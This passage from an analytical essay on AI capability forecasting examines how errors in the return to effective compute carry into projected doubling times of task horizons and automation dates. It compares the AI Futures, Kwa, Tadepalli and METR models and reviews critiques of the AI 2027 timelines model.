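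In its next update, the AI Futures Project called its reliance on horizons a serious weakness. Nobody knew which horizon an Automated Coder would need, and people disagreed strongly about whether the return was rising. The group therefore added two other ways to set the required effective compute.

Its preferred measure is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. A simple version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that current uplift is 2, that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one must then rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. By the same calculation, it would take 33 months if current uplift were only 1.2, and 13 months if it were 4, as an internal Anthropic survey suggested. Employees may well overestimate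 how much AI helps them, so the starting value is quite uncertain.

The other new measure is the leading AI company's revenue, which had grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points. At 2.7 points per doubling of effective compute, that would work out to 51% more revenue per doubling. The project acknowledges that revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much compute a company uses to serve customers, so this figure doesn't isolate the return to training.

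The methods based on horizons, uplift and revenue gave similar dates, which the developers found somewhat encouraging. But the same few people chose the parameters for each method, and they admit that their existing views may have influenced them, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Halstead thought the combined result was too confident, so he lowered the chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from the model's 70% to 60%, assuming that development goes as fast as technically possible.

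### Models without a task horizon

Kwa considers the horizon too poorly defined to settle whether its growth is superexponential. His alternative has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and relates effective compute directly to the fraction f of AI research tasks that AI can do:

f = 1 / (1 + (E_half / effective compute)^v)

E_half is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks. The exponent v sets how quickly that fraction rises with effective compute, so it serves as the return per doubling. Kwa's range for 1/v, from 1.5 to 4.2, implies that going from 50% to 73% of tasks takes 4.5 to 67 times as much effective compute, and that going from 50% to 99% takes 10 to 28 doublings.

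If compute and algorithms keep improving at current rates, Kwa's median date for 99% automation is in 2032. His model never reaches full automation and doesn't assume that the return per doubling rises, so a forecast can give fairly early dates without superexponential growth in the time horizon. But Kwa calls most of his inputs educated guesses, and names the link between effective compute and automation as one of the two main uncertainties. His model avoids the horizon's badly defined return per doubling, but researchers have hardly measured the return it uses instead.

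Older models, such as Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE, start with an estimate of how much effective compute AI would need to do all the tasks people do, based on comparisons with the human brain. They also estimate the gap in effective compute between automating 20% of tasks and automating all of them. This gap is a rough measure of the return per doubling, since each doubling automates more work when the gap is narrower.

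These models use a comparison with the brain to set an end point that doesn't depend on benchmark trends, but the comparison could be wrong by several factors of ten. At 3.89 doublings of effective compute a year, each factor of ten works out to a shift of about ten months in the forecast date.

Davidson's original settings gave human-level AI in 2040. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than he had assumed, and updating those inputs alone brought the date forward to the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE's median settings give 2034. Faster progress on benchmarks would bring Davidson's date forward again only if it led forecasters to raise their estimates of algorithmic progress or lower the compute requirement.

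## How do errors in the return carry into projected doubling times?

Estimates of the return on task horizons differ by a third or more, so a forecaster needs to know how much such an error changes the result. That depends on where the other inputs come from. Since the horizon grows at the rate g_Y = γ(g_C + g_A), its doubling time in years is

T = ln 2 / (γ (g_C + g_A))

where γ is the return, and g_C and g_A are the yearly logarithmic growth rates of training compute and algorithmic efficiency.

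Suppose first that γ and g_A come from separate sources, such as a study of model families and a study of algorithms. The doubling time T is then inversely proportional to γ. An estimate of γ that is 20% too low makes T 25% too long (1/0.8 = 1.25), which in the worked example would turn 6.8 months into 8.5. An estimate that is 20% too high makes T only 17% too short.

An error in g_A, the rate of algorithmic progress, has a smaller effect because g_A is only part of the sum that gives the growth in effective compute. In the worked example, g_A makes up 47% of the sum, so a 20% error in g_A changes the sum by about 9%. Errors in γ and in the sum multiply. If both are 20% too low, the projected doubling time is 56% too long, but if γ is 20% too low and the sum is 20% too high, the doubling time is only 4% too long (all these results are calculated by arithmetic).

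When the return and the growth of effective compute come from separate sources, a forecaster can find mistakes by checking the projected doubling time against the observed trend. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' older estimate of algorithmic progress, 2.83-fold a year, did not use task horizons. Combined with compute growth of 4.2-fold a year, it gives a calculated doubling time of 7.4 months if γ is 0.454 and 5.4 months if γ is 0.62. METR's trend since 2023 has a doubling time of 4.3 months, so a forecaster who compared these figures would know that at least one input was wrong or had changed.

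### When the errors cancel

Forecasters often infer algorithmic progress from the horizon trend itself, by attributing to algorithms whatever growth compute doesn't explain. Putting that remainder, g_Y/γ − g_C, back into the formula gives

γ (g_C + g_Y/γ − g_C) = g_Y

Both γ and g_C cancel out of the projected doubling time. If γ is too low, the inferred rate of algorithmic progress is too high by exactly the amount needed to reproduce the trend.

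A forecast that assumes every input will keep its present pace is therefore only as uncertain as the trend. METR's 95% interval for the doubling time, which Tadepalli uses in his work on AI research, is 162 to 223 days for 2019 to 2025, and 107 to 161 days for the period since 2023. Uncertainty about γ doesn't widen either interval. But the formula fits the past with any γ, so a good fit doesn't show that the estimate of γ is accurate.

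### When compute growth slows

The cancellation stops when an input changes pace. If the growth rate of compute changes by Δ and algorithms keep improving as before, the horizon's new growth rate is

γ (g_C + Δ + g_A) = g_Y + γΔ

The old trend still fixes g_Y, but γ now determines how much the change in compute growth affects the horizon's growth. If the natural logarithm of the horizon grows by 1.22 a year and that of compute by 1.43, halving compute growth gives a Δ of −0.715. The table shows the new doubling time for three values of γ, calculated from these rates. The original doubling time is 6.8 months.

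| Algorithmic progress | γ = 0.35 | γ = 0.454 | γ = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its old rate | 8.6 months | 9.3 months | 10.5 months |
| Slows by a quarter | 10.5 months | 11.1 months | 11.9 months |
| Halves, like compute growth | 13.6 months | 13.6 months | 13.6 months |

(The first worked example gave 9.2 months for the middle case in the top row, because it used less rounded inputs.)

Here, a γ that is too low makes the new doubling time too short, whereas with separate sources it makes the doubling time too long. The low γ overstates algorithms' share of past growth and so understates the effect of losing compute. The effect is also weaker. A γ of 0.35 is 23% below 0.454 but makes the new doubling time only 8% shorter.

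In the bottom row γ cancels again because the sum in brackets has halved. Here algorithmic progress depends on compute for experiments, as Whitfill and colleagues assume. For a forecaster who accepts 0.454, the top and bottom rows differ by 4.3 months per doubling, while varying γ across its whole range changes the top row by only 1.9 months. How strongly algorithms depend on compute therefore matters more here than the exact return.

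A slowdown in compute growth has less effect on the faster recent trend if algorithmic progress doesn't slow too. A doubling time of four months means growth of 2.08 a year. If γ is still 0.454 and compute still grows by 1.43, compute accounts for only 31% of that growth, compared with 53% on the older trend. Halving compute growth would then lengthen the doubling time from 4 months to 4.7. If the trend sped up because γ had risen to 0.77, the same slowdown would lengthen it to 5.4 months. If algorithmic progress also halved, the doubling time would be 8.0 months for either value of γ (all arithmetic).

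### From doubling times to dates

The time horizon must double 3.4 times to go from 16 hours, METR's limit for reliable measurements, to a working month of 167 hours. The next table shows 3.4 multiplied by each doubling time above, assuming that any slowdown in compute begins when the horizon reaches 16 hours.

| Doubling time before | Compute growth | Algorithmic progress | γ | Doubling time after | Wait for a working month |
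|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.8 months | Unchanged | Unchanged | Any | 6.8 months | 23 months |
| 6.8 months | Halved | Unchanged | 0.35 | 8.6 months | 29 months |
| 6.8 months | Halved | Unchanged | 0.454 | 9.3 months | 31 months |
| 6.8 months | Halved | Unchanged | 0.60 | 10.5 months | 36 months |
| 6.8 months | Halved | Halved | Any | 13.6 months | 46 months |
| 4 months | Unchanged | Unchanged | Any | 4.0 months | 14 months |
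| 4 months | Halved | Unchanged | 0.454 | 4.7 months | 16 months |
| 4 months | Halved | Unchanged | 0.77 | 5.4 months | 18 months |
| 4 months | Halved | Halved | Any | 8.0 months | 27 months |

If γ is 0.77 rather than 0.454, the wait after a slowdown from the four-month trend is about two months longer. Even without a slowdown, the wait ranges from 12 to 18 months across METR's interval for the trend since 2023. An error in the starting horizon also shifts the dates. If the true horizon is 8 hours when METR's tasks indicate 16, every date moves one doubling time later, and METR considers an error of that size normal.

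In practice, algorithmic progress would probably slow with a delay. If half of the remaining gap between its old and new rates closed each year, the wait from the 6.8-month trend would be about 39 months at a γ of 0.454, between the 31 and 46 months in the table. Raising γ from 0.35 to 0.60 would lengthen that wait only from 37 months to 41. On the four-month trend, the wait would be about 19 months at a γ of 0.454. About two-thirds of the adjustment would have taken place by then, compared with about 90% by the end of the 39-month wait (all arithmetic).

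### Sampling inputs that depend on each other

Forecasters often handle uncertain inputs with a Monte Carlo simulation. They choose a range of plausible values for each input, draw one value from each range at random, calculate the result, and repeat thousands of times. The spread of the results is their estimate of the uncertainty. The method works only if the values used in each calculation could all be true together.

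Suppose a forecaster considers γ equally likely to be 0.35, 0.454 or 0.60. On the older trend, those values imply algorithmic progress of about 8-fold, 3.5-fold and 1.8-fold a year. If the forecaster draws γ and algorithmic progress independently, all nine combinations in the table are equally likely. The doubling times are calculated from these values, assuming compute grows as before.

| | 8-fold progress | 3.5-fold progress | 1.8-fold progress |
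|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.35 | 6.8 months | 8.8 months | 11.7 months |
| γ = 0.454 | 5.3 months | 6.8 months | 9.0 months |
| γ = 0.60 | 4.0 months | 5.2 months | 6.8 months |

Only the three combinations on the diagonal match the trend the forecaster took the numbers from. The other six would still make up two-thirds of the simulation, and they would widen the range of present doubling times to between 4 and almost 12 months. If compute growth halves, the three consistent combinations give doubling times of 8.6 to 10.5 months, while all nine give 5 to 18 months.

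The general rule follows from the logarithm of T. Writing G for the sum g_C + g_A,

Var(ln T) = Var(ln γ) + Var(ln G) + 2 Cov(ln γ, ln G)

When G is inferred as g_Y/γ and the trend g_Y is known exactly, any error that raises ln γ lowers ln G by the same amount. Their covariance is therefore −Var(ln γ), and the variance of ln γ + ln G, which is the two variances plus twice the covariance, is zero. Drawing γ and G independently omits the covariance and gives a variance of 2Var(ln γ).

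The remedy is to draw the trend, the growth of compute and γ in each round, and to calculate algorithmic progress from them. Whitfill and colleagues did something similar to get the interval around their 3.5-fold estimate. They resampled METR's data 10,000 times and drew γ from a normal distribution around their own estimate of it.

Combining only the resulting interval, 1.9-fold to 37-fold, with a fixed γ of 0.454 ignores that link. Calculating the present doubling time from the formula would then give a range of 3.6 to 8.7 months, wider than METR's direct interval of 5.3 to 7.3 months for 2019 to 2025.

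Independent draws can also make the spread too narrow. Tadepalli simulates whether AI progress could keep accelerating with compute and the number of human researchers held fixed, which he calls a software-driven intelligence explosion. In his model, this happens only if AI systems become more efficient fast enough and also take over the remaining human research tasks fast enough. The second condition depends on how much of the growth in task horizons comes from software, so he multiplies the horizon's growth rate by 46%, Whitfill and colleagues' estimate of the share due to algorithms.

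Tadepalli draws his inputs independently because, he says, they come from unrelated data sources. But the 46% software share and the growth rate of 1.93 a year aren't entirely unrelated, since both rest on METR's horizons. The 46% comes from the older, slower trend, while the 1.93 comes from the trend since 2023. If γ is 0.454 and compute grows by 1.43 a year, compute accounts for 0.65 of the 1.93, and software accounts for the other 1.28, or 66% (my calculation).

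If γ and compute growth stay the same, faster horizon growth should therefore mean a larger software share. Over Tadepalli's range for horizon growth, 1.57 to 2.36 a year, software-driven growth would then vary by a factor of 1.9. With the share fixed at 46%, it varies by a factor of only 1.5 (my calculation). His range for the share, 31% to 71%, includes the 66%, but he draws the share independently of horizon growth, so a 66% share is as likely to be paired with slow growth as with fast growth.

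He does keep one important link between his two conditions, which each compare a rate of progress with the growth of research staff. In each round, he uses the same draw of staff growth for both. The efficiency condition holds in 56% of his draws and the task condition in 85%. If they were independent, they would hold together in about 48% of draws (0.56 × 0.85). They actually hold together in 49%, so the link makes little difference here.

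The AI Futures Project also specified correlations between some of its model's inputs. The inputs that govern coding progress tend to be high or low together with those that govern research taste, the ability to choose good experiments. This makes very early and very late dates more common than they would be if the inputs were drawn independently.

### Errors that grow with the length of the forecast

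So far, we have assumed that the error in γ is constant. A constant error changes every doubling time by the same percentage, so the error in a forecast date grows in proportion to how far away the date is. If the true γ drifts as models improve, the error in the date grows faster than that, because each doubling time differs more from the forecaster's estimate than the one before.

The AI Futures Model's difficulty factor, d, can describe such a drift. If effective compute grows steadily and the first doubling after 16 hours takes T, the total wait for n doublings is

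T (1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d)

When the drift is small, this wait differs from the constant-return wait by roughly T(1 − d)·n(n − 1)/2, so the error grows roughly as the square of the number of doublings.

The table compares doubling times that drift slightly up or down with one that is 10% longer throughout. It starts from 16 hours and a doubling time of four months. The waits are in months, calculated from these figures assuming a working year of 2,000 hours.

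| Milestone | Doublings | Constant return | 10% longer throughout | Rising return, d = 0.95 | Falling return, d = 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working month | 3.4 | 13.5 | 14.9 | 12.7 | 14.4 |
| Working year | 7.0 | 27.9 | 30.6 | 24.0 | 32.4 |
| Ten working years | 10.3 | 41.2 | 45.3 | 32.8 | 52.2 |

For tasks that take a working month, the drift changes the wait by less than a month, which is less than the constant 10% error does. For tasks that take ten working years, it changes the wait by 8 to 11 months. A drift this small would be hard to detect in data on short tasks, because it would change the first few doubling times by only days or weeks.

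When Whitfill and colleagues used a slightly curved fit as a robustness check, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon rose from two years to seven.

### What critics and sensitivity analyses found

The original timelines model behind *AI 2027* is the best-known example of an influential drift parameter. In its "superexponential" version, each doubling of the horizon took 10% less time than the last, before counting any speed-up from AI research assistants. With steady inputs, this means the return rises by 11% per doubling.

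In 2025 a computational physicist worked through the model's code and published a critique, pointing out that the modellers had drawn most inputs from wide ranges but had fixed the starting horizon and the 10% reduction in each successive doubling time at single values. The 10% reduction also sets a date by which the horizon becomes infinite, because the doubling times can never add up to more than the first one divided by the reduction. With a first doubling time of 4.5 months, the limit is 45 months.

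The 45-month limit doesn't depend on the starting horizon or the required one. A model that began with a horizon of one nanosecond and needed one of a trillion years would still get there within 45 months. But the limit depends heavily on how much less time each doubling takes than the one before. It works out to 90 months if the reduction is 5% per doubling, and 30 months if it is 15%. The modellers used 10% in their simulations but 15% in a graph they published alongside the scenario.

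The critic also fitted two curves with three parameters each to METR's 11 data points. The curves matched the past data almost equally well, but one projected an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. This is the strongest part of the critique, because it shows that we can't tell from the historical trend alone how the return will drift.

By the time the critic published, an updated version of the model already used a range of values for the reduction. The modellers acknowledged several of the other errors he had found and offered him a $500 bounty, but still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility. They also challenged critics to build a better model. He declined, and argued that people should instead make plans that work under extreme uncertainty.

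The forecast had a larger source of error than the drift, however. With the modellers' central values, switching to a plain exponential moved the date for a superhuman coder from January 2027 to September 2028. Their replacement model of December 2025 gave a date about five years later than the original. They attributed about two of those years to weaker speed-ups from AI before coding is fully automated, and about one year each to lower estimates of compute and staff growth, to modelling compute for experiments, and to changes in other inputs, mostly those that govern the horizon's growth.

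In the replacement model, the drift affects both the date of the Automated Coder and what happens afterwards. When one user raised the difficulty factor from 0.90 to 1.00, the projected time between the Automated Coder and superintelligence grew from 2.7 years to more than four.

A developer then tested whether the factor was responsible. He set it to 0.99, which put the Automated Coder in January 2040 and superintelligence four years and two months later. When he instead kept the factor at its original value and lengthened the present doubling time to 9.5 months, the Automated Coder arrived in December 2039 and superintelligence followed after the same gap. He argued that a delay in the first stage also slows the second because compute grows more slowly by 2040.

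METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) does not use time horizons, but its dates still depend on how much automation each doubling of effective compute buys. In this model, effective compute initially grows about 13-fold a year. If that pace continued, going from 50% to 99% automation of AI research would take 2.7 years at the high end of METR's range for this return and 7.5 years at the low end (our calculation).

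METR varied one input at a time, drew the others at random, and recorded the median date of 99% automation. The return and the rate at which software improvements get harder to find had the largest effects. But a low return alone pushed the median into 2036 only if going from 50% to 73% automation took more than a 37-fold gain in efficiency. METR thinks a date after 2036 would require both a low return and software improvements that quickly get harder to find. The relative importance of labour and compute in research had little effect, because both grow quickly in the model.

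That analysis drew the inputs independently. Evidence about past automation would link some of them, just as the horizon trend links γ and algorithmic progress. In an example from the online discussion of the model, AI could do 20% of research tasks at the start of 2025 and 37.5% a year later. If the log odds of automation kept rising at that rate, AI would reach 99% in late 2031, regardless of how much of the rate came from the return and how much from growth in effective compute (arithmetic).

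This check depends on the accuracy of the starting figures. If the automated share at the start of 2025 was 30% instead of 20%, the same calculation puts 99% automation in about 2041. METR thinks testing the model against past data probably isn't feasible, because AI automated so little research before 2025.

Tadepalli measured sensitivity differently, with Sobol indices. An input's index is the share of the outcome's variance that would disappear, on average, if researchers learned that input's true value. In his analysis, the outcome is whether a draw leads to a software-driven explosion.

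| Input | Share of the variance it explains |
|---|---|
| Growth of AI efficiency | 45% |
| Growth of research staff | 11% |
| Distribution of task lengths | 2% |
| How easily research tasks substitute for each other | 2% |
| Software's share of horizon growth | 1% |
| Growth of the task horizon | 0% |

An explosion occurred in 85% of the draws in the fastest fifth for efficiency growth and in none of those in the slowest fifth. But Tadepalli mainly uses "efficiency" to refer to the compute needed to run a model at a fixed level of performance on a task, so his range can't simply replace g_A in the formula for T.

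The software share, which depends on γ, seems to have almost no bearing on whether the task condition holds. At Tadepalli's central values, the condition's ratio is 3.45 and needs only to exceed one, so the software share could fall from 46% to about 13% before the condition failed (arithmetic). The software share would matter a great deal for estimating how long the horizon would take to double after compute stopped growing. On the older trend, that doubling time would be 22 months with a software share of 31% and 9.6 months with a share of 71% (arithmetic).
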